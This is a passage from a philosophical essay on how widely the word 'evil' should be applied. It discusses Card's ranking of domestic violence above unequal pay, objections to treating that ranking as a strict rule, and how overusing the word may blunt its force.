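People have used "evil" far too widely in the past. Formosa, drawing partly on Kekes, lists homosexuality, sex outside marriage, work on Sunday and playing cards among the things people have called evil. These judgements did damage, and a definition that requires grave harm would have shown that most of them were mistaken.

Using the word too narrowly also does damage. If we save it for genocide and serial killers, we may overlook the well-liked man who has terrorised his wife for twenty years. Barry remarks that neighbours of a serial killer typically say he seemed like such a nice boy, and neighbours of violent husbands probably say the same. Someone who expects evil to look monstrous will be slow to believe the wife. Card's definition helps because it puts domestic violence in the same class as crimes that people readily condemn.

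Card puts domestic violence ahead of equal pay because money, time and attention are limited and should go to the worst wrongs first. A woman who earns less than a male colleague suffers an injustice, but she can still be safe at home.

This is a good reason to think violence worse than unequal pay, but it doesn't quite show that campaigners should always deal with it first. *Inequity/Iniquity* (2004), a reply to Card, accepts that injustice should not take priority over evil but finds some choices difficult, such as those between small evils and middle-sized injustices. A charity might have to choose between paying for one more bed in a refuge and winning a court case that opens a whole profession to women. It isn't obvious that the bed must come first. Some of the women who gain a salary may also be able to leave violent men, which is the kind of connection Brennan had in mind. Card's priority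 makes more sense as a strong presumption than as a rule.

Formosa hopes that the word can also move bystanders, who find it easy to ignore a distant "conflict" and harder to ignore an evil. There is some evidence that strong words have this effect, at least on governments. In May 1994, during the killing in Rwanda, a Pentagon discussion paper warned that a finding of genocide could commit the United States to "do something", and for weeks officials avoided the term. But "genocide" is backed by a treaty, while the force of "evil" depends entirely on people using it seriously. Singer quotes the American anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist, who said that "the lefties, the takers, the coercive utopians" were not stupid but evil. People who are used to hearing opponents called evil over taxes may not pay much attention when someone calls a massacre evil.
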